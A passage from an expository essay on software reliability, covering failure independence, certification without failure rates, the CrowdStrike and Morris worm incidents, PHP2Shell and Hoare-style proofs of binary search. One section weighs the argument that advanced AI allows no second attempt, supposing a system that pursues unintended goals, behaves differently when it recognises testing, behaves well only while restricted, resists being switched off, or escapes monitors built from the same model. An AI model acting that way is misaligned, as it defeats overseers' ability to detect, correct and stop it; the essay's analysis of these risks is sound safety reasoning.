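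Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This average somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program that any two sound ones could outvote. The worst groups failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

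AI has therefore made extra versions easy to produce, but they are still not independent. A threefold reduction in failures is useful, but it isn't enough to justify a claim of 10^-9.

Identical copies offer no protection against a software fault that they share. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's orientation and movement, so that one could take over if the other broke. Both ran the same software. During the flight, a routine whose results meant nothing after lift-off tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number was too big, and the program had no guard on that conversion. The European Space Agency's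 summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), records that the two systems failed simultaneously.

Ariane 5 is an example of common-cause failure, but it does not support the arithmetic behind premise 2. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) point out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that this fault was certain to destroy the mission, so a single realistic test would have revealed it.

Butler and Finelli's reasoning is also awkward for advocates of proof, because if no experiment can confirm a rate of 10^-9, none can show that formal verification achieves it. Butler and Finelli accept this, and write that the choice between voting versions and formal verification must rest on extrapolation or on "nonexperimental reasoning".

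### Certifying software without a failure rate

Aviation regulators have largely stopped asking for a software failure rate. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main guidance for approving airliner software. Daniels and Tudor quote it as saying that developing software to one of its levels of rigour "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". It also states that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers must instead meet objectives for how they write, review and test the software, and they may offer formal proof as part of the evidence.

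Littlewood and Strigini had criticised the same policy in earlier editions of the guidance. They argued that an aircraft needs a very low failure probability and that, because nobody can demonstrate it, regulators accept much weaker evidence. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements that apply to everything else on board.

Daniels and Tudor reply with the safety record. When they wrote, 27,012 commercial jets were in service, and DO-178C and its predecessor had governed aircraft software for nearly 30 years. They report that in that time investigators had not blamed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service on such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. Faulty requirements did contribute to accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The record is impressive, even though both authors work for companies in this business and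 Tudor's sells a formal verification tool.

The record of the world's jets is good evidence that the approval process works, but much weaker evidence about any one new program. If each jet flies about 3,300 hours a year, as Littlewood and Strigini's fleet calculation implies, the world's jets together log around 90 million hours annually, roughly the same as 10,000 copies of a program running continuously. Even if every jet carried the same program, unchanged, it would take about 50 years without a failure to support a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour at 99% confidence. But jets carry many different programs, and developers revise them.

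Littlewood grants that some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable, and that the service record of recent airliners proved right the engineers who had vouched for them. But he questions whether anyone can know a system is that reliable before it enters service. He writes that the engineers of Ariane 5 were no less competent, yet they were wrong about their system.

### Where testing can support a number

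Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that failing to quantify reliability can misdirect safety work. Ashmore describes safety analysts who give software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^-31, so that it has almost no effect on the calculation. They then work on improving some mechanical part, when the software might be the greater danger. Even an estimate accurate only to a factor of ten would help them decide what to improve.

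He also shows that such estimates are sometimes practical. For software that acts on separate requests, the formula gives a number of tests instead of hours. Ruling out a failure probability of one in a million per request, at 99% confidence, takes about 4.6 million successful tests. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a single core could finish in about four hours. He estimates that within a day, a modest 32-core machine could test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags.

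This is consistent with Butler and Finelli, whose own calculations include the same exception. They estimate that a system handling one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second, and nobody can slow it down. Ashmore agrees that for continuously running software, the 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". He also assumes an automatic oracle and tests that resemble real use.

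Premise 2 therefore holds for a program in continuous control of an aircraft, but not for many shutdown systems, which may act only a few times in a plant's life. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England shows how much testing is possible. Its main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers originally wanted no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts judged that the evidence from analysis, testing and the development process supported only one in 1,000, but after re-examining the safety of the whole plant, they found that this was enough. According to Littlewood, engineers later ran a statistical test long enough to support the stricter figure, which required about 46,000 demands without failure.

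Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around the software so that no program has to be ultra-reliable. When they wrote, British nuclear guidelines did not allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safeguards.

### The probability that a program has no dangerous fault

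Bertolino and Strigini offer a different way to reach long periods of safe operation. Instead of estimating how often a program fails, an assessor estimates the probability that it contains no dangerous fault at all, which they call the probability of perfection. A perfect program survives any number of runs, and a faulty one may also be lucky, so

P(no failure in T runs) = P(perfect) + P(faulty) × P(no failure in T runs, if faulty)

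The probability of no failure can never be less than P(perfect), however large T becomes. A failure rate alone gives no such lower limit. For a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime, a failure probability of one in ten million per flight leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure. For a million cars making three billion trips in total, even a probability of one in a billion per trip makes at least one failure about 95% likely. An assessor who is justifiably 90% sure that the program has no dangerous fault can claim at least a 90% chance of no failure in either case.

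The hard part is justifying the 90%. Bertolino and Strigini find such a claim plausible for very simple, heavily checked programs, or where a formal proof excludes one kind of dangerous behaviour. They would want statistics on how often similar proofs had missed a fault, but note that nobody was collecting them. They also recommend testing to guard against the remaining 10%, because a faulty program might fail on its first flight, as Ariane 5's did.

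Littlewood combines an estimate of how often one system fails with an estimate of how likely another is to contain a fault. Sizewell B, for example, has a complex main system and a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Suppose that testing supports a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand for a main system, and that a proof leaves a 1% chance that its simple backup has a fault. Littlewood assumes the worst, that a faulty backup would fail every time the main system did. Multiplying the two figures gives a probability of 10^-6 per demand that both fail, a hundred times lower than for the main system alone. This calculation assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault. Littlewood finds that much easier to believe than independence between the failures of two versions.

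Later researchers have tried to assume less about what the assessor believes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let an assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then find the worst forecast consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and has no idea how often it would fail otherwise. After any number of successful demands, the chance that the same number again will succeed is at least 97%, compared with even odds for an assessor who starts with almost no knowledge. But if the future is a thousand times longer than the test, that minimum drops to about 90%. The minimum reflects the worst case, a faulty program that fails just rarely enough to pass the test. Over the long periods that matter for a large fleet, almost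 all the assurance has to come from the assessor's initial 90% confidence that the program is perfect. A proof could contribute to that confidence in a way that more testing cannot.

Self-driving cars can hardly use this argument. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats their software as certain to contain faults, because it relies on machine learning to perform a complex task, so the evidence has to come from mileage. A fleet would need to drive 460 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has no more than one per 100 million miles. Any important change to the software would cast doubt on whether the earlier miles still counted. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared classical and Bayesian methods for a fleet that had already had 43 fatalities, and found that all of them required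 a prohibitive number of miles.

One response is to release autonomous cars in stages, using a small fleet's safe driving as evidence for enlarging it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent work on this approach, which is called confidence bootstrapping. Staged release limits the harm while evidence is scarce, but some of the evidence comes from exposing the public to the risk.

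Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that count failures without recording their type, even when they try to interpret the logs cautiously. For example, if a safety monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, it might have braked needlessly four times or missed four real hazards, and such a log would not show which.

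## Failures that spread to other machines or cannot be undone

Developers who release self-driving cars in stages rely on learning from failures in service. According to premise 3, this doesn't work for some programs, because their failures spread or cannot be undone.

The premise is too strong if taken literally. Engineers learned a great deal from the Therac-25, but only after patients had died. A failure is acceptable as a lesson only if the people it harms can bear the harm and someone can act on the lesson before the same failure happens elsewhere. Three properties of a failure can prevent it from meeting these conditions.

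A failure *escapes* if trouble on one machine causes trouble on others that were working properly. It is *simultaneous* if it occurs on many machines at about the same time, whether or not they affect each other. It is *irreversible* if people cannot afterwards restore what it damaged.

These properties often occur separately. The Therac-25's overdoses were irreversible, but each machine could injure only the patient on its own table. If a company sends a faulty file to a million computers and they all crash within the hour, the failure is simultaneous but hasn't escaped from one computer to another. It is a common-cause failure, like that of Ariane 5's two inertial reference systems. The properties also require different safeguards. Isolating a machine prevents escape, while backups make some damage reversible but don't stop a program from spreading.

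### The arithmetic of a large fleet

Suppose a fault causes a failure once in every million hours of running. A single machine would fail about once in 114 years. If 8.5 million machines ran the same program, one of them would fail every seven minutes or so, which is 8.5 failures an hour and about 204 a day. (Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.)

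If the machines fail independently, a large fleet helps the developer test and debug. They get about 200 reports on the first day, each from one inconvenienced user, and have a good chance of finding the cause within the week.

But a fault that crashed all 8.5 million machines at the same moment, once every 114 years, would have the same failure rate per machine-hour. The developer would get no reports until millions arrived at once. Which pattern occurs depends on the trigger, since an unusual series of keystrokes affects one machine at a time, whereas a date or an update can affect them all together.

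Staged release is the usual safeguard against simultaneous failure. The developer releases a new version to a small group of machines, often called a ring, and moves on to a larger ring if nothing goes wrong. If the first ring has 10,000 machines and runs for a day, it accumulates 240,000 machine-hours. A fault that causes an average of one failure per million machine-hours has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%, of showing up in that time. With 100,000 machines, the chance is about 91%.

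A fault that crashes every machine immediately would show up in a ring of ten machines. But staged release offers no protection against a fault that appears only on a particular date, like the one in Daniels and Tudor's imaginary program, which mishandles 29 February. Such a program would pass through every ring, and then the whole fleet would fail on the same day.

### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the Internet, which connected about 60,000 computers at the time. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security and meant the worm to spread widely without interfering with anyone's work.

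To go unnoticed, the worm had to avoid piling up on any one computer, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy before copying itself there. If the reply was yes, it normally did not copy itself. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them reply yes falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He expected shutdowns to clear away the extra copies, because shutting down a computer killed the worm, and computers were typically shut down every week or two.

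Morris's plan depended on how many times the worm would check computers that already had it, a number he badly underestimated. On average, each copy produced one extra copy for every seven replies saying that a computer was already infected. The extra copies would tend to die out if each copy received fewer than seven such replies before a shutdown killed it. With more than seven, they would multiply, and every new copy would make its own checks.

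The check was also faulty. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report that their team at MIT took the worm apart and found several timing errors. When several copies started on a computer within a few seconds of each other, some abandoned the check, and it could never stop them afterwards. A copy could also abandon the check if the computer responded slowly. Extra copies slowed the computer, so the check became less reliable as copies accumulated.

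Morris could hardly have seen these problems by running the worm on one computer, because they depended on how many copies were active at once. A trial on a few dozen computers on an isolated network might have revealed them. But he released the worm onto the Internet and had no way to recall it. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The network was so clogged that the message got through too late.

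Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. Press reports put the number at about 6,000. According to GAO (1989), the investigative office of the US Congress, this figure reportedly came from MIT, which estimated that 10% of its own machines were infected, and somebody then applied that percentage to the whole Internet. But the worm ran on only two families of computer, and the proportion of vulnerable machines differed between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought the total was between 1,000 and 3,000. Fifteen years later, Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. The worm may have reached anywhere from under 2% to 10% of the Internet. The Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

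The failure spread to other machines, but it could be undone. Spafford recounts that programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures in less than 12 hours. Most sites had removed the worm within two days. Many had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. GAO notes that this worked in the short run but made it harder for news of the repairs to reach them.

The Morris worm destroyed no files. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased them or altered them unnoticed for weeks. People had time to study the worm and repair their systems largely because Morris had not written it to do lasting damage.

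### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single bad memory access can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, which go through extensive testing, including fuzzing and Microsoft's certification process. It also sends out data files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour, so the sensor can respond to new kinds of attack without a change to its code.

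In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that supplied them provided only 20, so any attempt to read the 21st would go past the end of the list in memory. Each pattern had a matching rule for every input. For about five months, the rule for the 21st was always a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read that input.

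The tests missed the mismatch for the same reason. CrowdStrike had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, and all of them had a wildcard in the 21st position. The new type also passed a stress test, which used a pattern designed to match any value.

Before release, a separate program called the Content Validator checked each new file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, so it approved patterns that the sensor could not handle. The validator and the definition were based on the same wrong assumption, much like the tests and the code in de Moura's encryption example. Running each new pattern in the sensor could have exposed the mistake, but CrowdStrike did not then require this for every pattern.

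On 19 July, the company released a file containing a pattern with a real rule for the 21st input. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there, and the computer crashed.

Repairing the computers was slow because the sensor's kernel driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a corrected file. Technicians had to start these machines in recovery mode, one by one, and delete the faulty file. In a statement accompanying its analysis, *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), CrowdStrike reported that many systems were back within hours and that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online by 29 July. Nearly all the computers could therefore be restored, but the effects on people who had depended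 on them that day may not all have been reversible.

The incident also shows that a long record of failure-free running can mislead. A fleet of 8.5 million computers needs only about 23 days to accumulate the 4.6 billion failure-free hours that would support a rate of one failure per billion hours, and this fault went about five months without causing a crash. Those hours were little evidence of what would happen when a single new file changed the inputs on millions of machines at once.

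Staged release would have almost completely answered premise 3 in this case. The fault crashed computers quickly and visibly and did not depend on anything specific to one customer, so a first ring of a few hundred computers would very probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for these files, with a waiting period before each larger ring, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

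The company also added a check that compares the numbers of inputs when its engineers build the sensor. It found no similar mismatch in any other type of pattern. The check doesn't run the sensor, so it doesn't depend on a tester choosing the right pattern.

### When a repair alerts attackers

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders run their own programs on a web server without logging in. Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

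*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the maintainers had known about one of the flaws for two years, since an outside security audit in 2024. They were a small team that made decisions by consensus, and they could not agree on a repair. Some options would have stopped existing programs from working or given attackers a new way to overload servers. Others would have required changes to many extensions written by other people. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

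Whittaker writes that in 2026, researchers at a firm called Calif used AI to develop working attacks. A fault that had seemed harmless in 2024 was now dangerous, although the faulty code had not changed. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP language, called the delay "a structural failure" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

Unlike most repairs, a security repair can put some users in more danger when it is released, because it shows attackers which code was wrong. Users who install it are protected, but attackers can now look for the same flaw on all the other machines. Maintainers therefore often prepare security repairs in secret and agree on a date to publish them.

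Details of the flaws leaked a day before the scheduled patch, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. One software supplier, Chainguard, had shipped the fixes early, and its chief executive justified this by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up.

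*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and says that mass activity began shortly after their release. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had been installed. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in the meantime.

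The defenders seem to have won this race. By 30 October, according to Whittaker, they had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to answer, because the precautions may be why so little happened.

Staged release would have been a poor safeguard here. If the maintainers had given the repair to 1% of servers first, they would have risked revealing the flaws to attackers while the other 99% were still exposed. Releasing a repair to everyone at once avoids this problem, but a mistake in the repair could then make many machines fail at the same time, as CrowdStrike's file did. Anyone who issues an urgent security update has to weigh these two dangers, often with very little time.

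Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders cannot keep winning such races now that AI finds faults so quickly. Its main example is Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In a single month, with the help of several AI models, among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Mozilla repaired 423 security bugs in Firefox, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois expects attackers to use similar tools and wants developers to prove critical components correct before releasing them.

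The Mozilla figure also gives some reason for hope. Attackers can no longer use those 423 bugs against an updated browser, and if AI finds faults faster than programmers introduce them, the total should fall. But faults must also be fixed, and PHP's maintainers could not agree on how to fix one flaw even with two years' notice.

### The argument that advanced AI allows no second attempt

Some researchers make a similar argument about advanced AI. They imagine a system that is more capable than its supervisors and pursues a goal the supervisors did not intend. Its failure could have all three dangerous properties, because copies on many machines might share the same fault, the system could affect other machines through networks, and people might be unable to switch it off or undo what it had done. If so, people would have no second attempt, as in Bostrom's argument about disasters that would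 end humanity.

Developers could test weaker systems first, but supporters of the argument doubt that the results would carry over to stronger ones. Suppose a developer trains a system to get people to click on recommended articles, using clicks as a rough measure of whether readers like them. A weak system may be able to get more clicks only by recommending better articles, so tests of it would not reveal that a stronger system may find ways of getting clicks that leave people worse off.

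People who say that powerful AI needs something close to a proof of safety may be making a moral claim, that running such a system without near-proof would be irresponsible, or a prediction, that doing so would almost certainly end in catastrophe. Premise 3 can support the moral claim, because a small chance of an irreversible disaster may be too much to accept, but it does not support the prediction, which would need separate evidence that bad outcomes are far more likely than good ones.

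Critics of the argument distinguish between the first attempt and the first deployment. Nobody can test a missile defence system against a real nuclear attack, but engineers can develop one through many rounds of simulation. The flight software of the US space shuttle is another encouraging example. After years of debugging and simulated flights, three successive versions of about 420,000 lines each had only one known error per version.

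Simulation allows a great deal of trial and error before anything is at stake, but how much confidence it justifies depends on how closely it matches reality. Engineers understand the physics of spaceflight well enough to simulate it accurately. A simulation for testing advanced AI, by contrast, might have to include people, companies and other software, and a capable system might behave differently if it recognised that it was in a simulation. Similarly, no amount of simulation can fully show how missile defence would perform in a real nuclear war.

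Critics also expect that before any AI system causes a catastrophe, weaker systems will fail for the same reasons, and people will survive those failures, understand them and fix the cause. If a system learns to work against its developers, it must at some point learn that doing so is worthwhile, and the developers might notice it then.

This reply holds only if every kind of catastrophic failure first appears in a milder form and developers then fix the real cause. Supporters of the argument doubt that milder failures will always come first, because some problems may arise only in very capable systems. Abilities may also develop unevenly, so a system that still fails at easy tasks could be much stronger elsewhere than its developers realise. The history of ordinary software gives some reason to doubt that developers will fix the real cause. AECL's first repair of the Therac-25 probably missed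 it, and PHP's maintainers were slow to repair a flaw they knew about.

Some people hope that other AI systems could detect and stop one that misbehaves, which would work best if the systems failed independently. Nogueira and colleagues tested AI-written programs on contest problems and found that the programs did not fail independently, and that voting helped less when they all came from one model. The experiment did not test supervision, but it suggests that developers should not assume that a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches will catch that system's mistakes.

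The most practical reply is limited deployment, in which developers restrict what an AI system can do and relax the restrictions as it proves reliable. This form of staged release should work well for ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code that a programmer can reject. It works less well for a system that behaves properly only while restricted. Like the program that mishandles 29 February, such a system could pass every stage, then fail only once it had enough freedom to do serious harm. Restrictions also make a system less useful, so developers competing for customers have a reason to relax them early.

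## What a formal proof about a program establishes

If a program's failures would be too harmful to learn from, its developers need a way to rule them out in advance. According to premise 4, a proof can do this for every behaviour of a program, within a mathematical model of the program and its machine. The easiest way to judge this claim is to follow a small proof from beginning to end.

The method is nearly as old as electronic computers. In his 1949 paper, Turing asked how to make sure that a routine is right and showed how to do it for a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition. Wiedijk points out in *A large routine* that Turing's three pages already contained the main concepts of modern verification. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) counts Turing's paper among three that started the field, along with Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs*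 (1967) and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969).

### Hoare's rules

A precondition is a statement that must be true before a piece of program runs, and a postcondition is one that must be true when it finishes. For the temperature-averaging routine, a suitable precondition is that the list is not empty. A Hoare triple, usually written {P} Q {R}, means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes.

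Hoare gave rules for proving such triples in a very simple programming language. The rule for assignments, which give a variable a new value, works backwards from the result. If x must be at most 10 after the program adds one to it, then x + 1 must be at most 10 beforehand, so x must be at most 9. Another rule joins two pieces of program into a sequence if the first guarantees what the second requires.

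Loops are harder because the number of passes may be unknown in advance. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. If each pass preserves the statement, it will still be true when the loop ends, however many passes that takes.

Hoare's example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using repeated subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r:
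    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

At the end, q should be the quotient and r the remainder. Dividing 17 by 5 goes like this:

| Passes completed | r | q | r + 5 × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The last column never changes, which suggests the invariant x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, when r equals x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds one to q, so r + y × q stays the same. The loop ends only when r is less than y, so q and r are then the correct quotient and remainder, whatever x and y were. Hoare's formal version takes 12 lines, each with the rule that justifies it.

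But if y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from r forever. The triple is still true, because it requires a correct result only if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes.

One proves that a loop ends by finding a variant, a whole number that decreases on every pass but can never fall below zero. Here r is a variant, provided that the precondition also requires y to be greater than 0.

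### A complete proof of binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array (a numbered row of values) by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the target. Programmers often get it wrong. Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, recounts that the computer scientist Jon Bentley set it as an exercise for professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs. After thirty minutes of testing and fixing their code, about 90% of them still had bugs in it.

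This standard version looks for a target t in an array A, whose n items have positions 0 to n − 1:

```
low := 0
high := n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if A[mid] < t:  low := mid + 1
    else if A[mid] > t:  high := mid − 1
    else:  return mid
return "not found"
```

The precondition is that the array is in ascending order, possibly with repeated values. The postcondition has two parts. If the program returns a position, the item there must be t, and if it returns "not found", t must not be in the array. Without the second part, a program that always returned "not found" would meet the specification.

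The invariant is that every item to the left of low is smaller than t and every item to the right of high is larger, so if t is in the array, it lies between low and high, inclusive. The invariant also requires that low is never below 0 and high is never above n − 1.

At the start, the invariant is true because there is nothing to the left of position 0 or to the right of position n − 1.

Now suppose it is true before some pass. Since low is no greater than high, the midpoint lies between them, so A[mid] exists. The array is sorted, so if A[mid] is smaller than t, everything to its left is too, and the program can safely move low to mid + 1. If A[mid] is larger than t, so is everything to its right, and the program can move high to mid − 1. Otherwise A[mid] equals t, and the program returns the correct position.

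If the loop ends without finding t, low has passed high. Every position is then either left of low or right of high, so every item is either smaller or larger than t, and "not found" is the correct answer.

The variant is the number of positions from low to high. Every pass that does not find t removes at least the midpoint, so the loop must end. In fact, each such pass removes at least half of the remaining positions, so a search of a million items takes at most 20 passes.

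This argument covers every sorted array, whatever its length or contents. The empty array needs no separate treatment. When the array is empty, high starts at −1, the loop never runs, and the program correctly returns "not found". The programmer who wrote the averaging routine overlooked this kind of input.

A computer can check the same argument. Dasdan wrote 21 correct versions of binary search and related functions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny proved them all. It rejected six versions with deliberate faults. One of these set high to mid instead of mid − 1. If a single item remains and it is larger than t, the loop repeats forever without changing anything. Dafny reported that the variant might not decrease.

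### The midpoint that came out negative

In 1983, Bentley used binary search in *Programming pearls*, a column for programmers, to show how ideas from verification could help people write correct code. He proved his program correct and tested it, but it contained a fault that went unnoticed for about two decades.

The fault is in the line that calculates the midpoint. A signed 32-bit integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. Suppose a search has reached low = 1,200,000,000 and high = 1,400,000,000. Their sum, 2.6 billion, is too large, and the computer typically wraps it round by subtracting 2^32, which gives −1,694,967,296. Half of that is −847,483,648, and no array has an item at that position. Writing the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2 gives 1.3 billion and avoids the problem, because no step produces a number larger than high.

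Bloch (2006) brought the fault to wide attention in *Extra, Extra*. The binary search he had written for Java's standard library contained the same mistake. It went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program and Sun, the company behind Java, received a report. The failure requires an array of roughly a billion items, a size that Bloch writes was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

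The proof above fails at the words "the midpoint lies between them". This is true of mathematical integers but not of 32-bit ones, so the proof is valid only for a computer with unlimited integers. According to Bertrand Meyer in Communications of the ACM, Bentley had called his proof "unfinished by some standards" and asked how to show that the program was free of errors such as overflow.

Hoare had dealt with this problem in 1969. He described three things that a computer might do when a result is too large: stop, use the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. He expected a proof that relied on one of these to state it as an assumption. In the search above, a computer that stops gives no answer, and one that wraps round gets a negative position. A computer that uses the largest number gets a midpoint of 1,073,741,823, which is less than the value of low. It then sets low to one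 more than this midpoint, calculates the same midpoint again and never finishes.

Modern verifiers also depend on such assumptions. *Overflow Checking*, part of the manual for the Go verifier Gobra, explains that Gobra ignores overflow unless the user turns the check on. With the check on, Gobra rejects the original midpoint calculation and accepts the repaired one. But if the array is slightly too long for 32-bit integers, Gobra accepts the repaired program only when it assumes 64-bit integers. In *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, Marché and Filliâtre used a tool that models machine integers, and it could not prove the original calculation free of overflow.

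Bloch concluded that "it is not sufficient merely to prove a program correct" and that one has to test it too. That is good advice, but Bentley had tested his program, and more tests would have helped only if one had used an enormous array. A proof that treated the program's integers as 32-bit would have exposed the fault without anyone having to run the program on such an array. Bloch's first fix for C was also wrong, because it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008, after a reader pointed out the mistake.

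The history of binary search therefore supports premise 4 only with its qualification, "within its model". The proof covered everything in its model, but the model did not include overflow.

### Weaker and stronger properties

Every proof that a program is "correct" shows that it has a particular property, and some properties are much stronger than others.

A program is free from crashes if it never stops with an error, such as a division by zero. It is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it should not. The overflow shows that these properties are different. In Java, which checks every array position before using it, the faulty search crashes but remains memory-safe. In C, the same search may read an unrelated part of memory and carry on.

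Developers don't have to write a program-specific specification for either property, because they want almost every program to have both. But a search that always returns "not found" also has both. To rule it out, developers have to prove functional correctness, which means that the program's results always match its specification, so someone has to write down what the results should be.

Even functional correctness may not be enough for security. A specification that covers only outputs would not exclude the timing leak in de Moura's hypothetical encryption library. To exclude it, the specification must also require that two runs differing only in the secret key take the same time. An ordinary Hoare triple cannot express this requirement directly, because it describes one run at a time and the requirement compares two.

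Other security properties are simpler. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, describes one for Cedar, a language organisations use to write rules about who may access what. The property is that the system must deny a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. People can understand and check a statement like this much more easily than a full specification of the system.

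A narrow property may also be much easier to prove automatically. GPUVerify, which Donaldson helped build before he turned to fuzzing, is designed to prove only that a program for a graphics chip has no data races. Such a program may run thousands of threads (tasks that run at the same time), but a data race always involves two of them. GPUVerify therefore examines an arbitrary pair of threads and makes almost no assumptions about what the rest do to shared memory. It handled most of the programs in the public collections that the team tried, and found several real races. It can raise false alarms when the absence of races depends on values written by other threads.

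### From specification to machine code

Engineers who verify a large system usually work from an abstract specification to machine code in several steps. At each step they write a more detailed description and prove that it refines the previous one. A detailed description refines an abstract one if it allows only behaviors that the abstract one also allows.

For example, a specification might require a search to return any position that holds t. If t occurs three times, binary search returns whichever copy it reaches first, while a search from left to right returns the leftmost. Both programs refine the specification. If a compiler then translates either program into machine code that refines it, the machine code also refines the specification. The proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert C compiler both use this idea.

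If machine code refines a short abstract specification, engineers can prove a property of the specification and know that the code has it too. This works for any property that each run has by itself, such as never returning a wrong position. It can fail for secrecy, because when the specification allows either of two answers, a program could refine it and still reveal a secret bit by using that bit to choose the answer.

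Hoare wrote that if the program, the compiler and the hardware were all shown to be correct, confidence in the program's results would be limited only by the reliability of the electronics. A gap in the proof of any of the three weakens that conclusion.

Some teams fill a gap with testing instead. Cedar has a specification in Lean, but customers use a version written in Rust. Pant reports that Cedar's developers run about 100 million random inputs through both versions every night and compare the results. The Lean version is an excellent oracle, but the tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, so they could miss a rare disagreement.

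### Why no tool can verify every program

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, even one as simple as eventually stopping.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument that no tool can always tell whether a program will stop on a given input. Suppose such a tool existed. Someone could then write a program q that takes another program, p, as its input and uses the tool to find out whether p would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, q enters an endless loop, and if the answer is no, q stops immediately. When q is run on its own text, it runs for ever if the tool predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tool predicts that it will run for ever, so the tool is wrong in either case.

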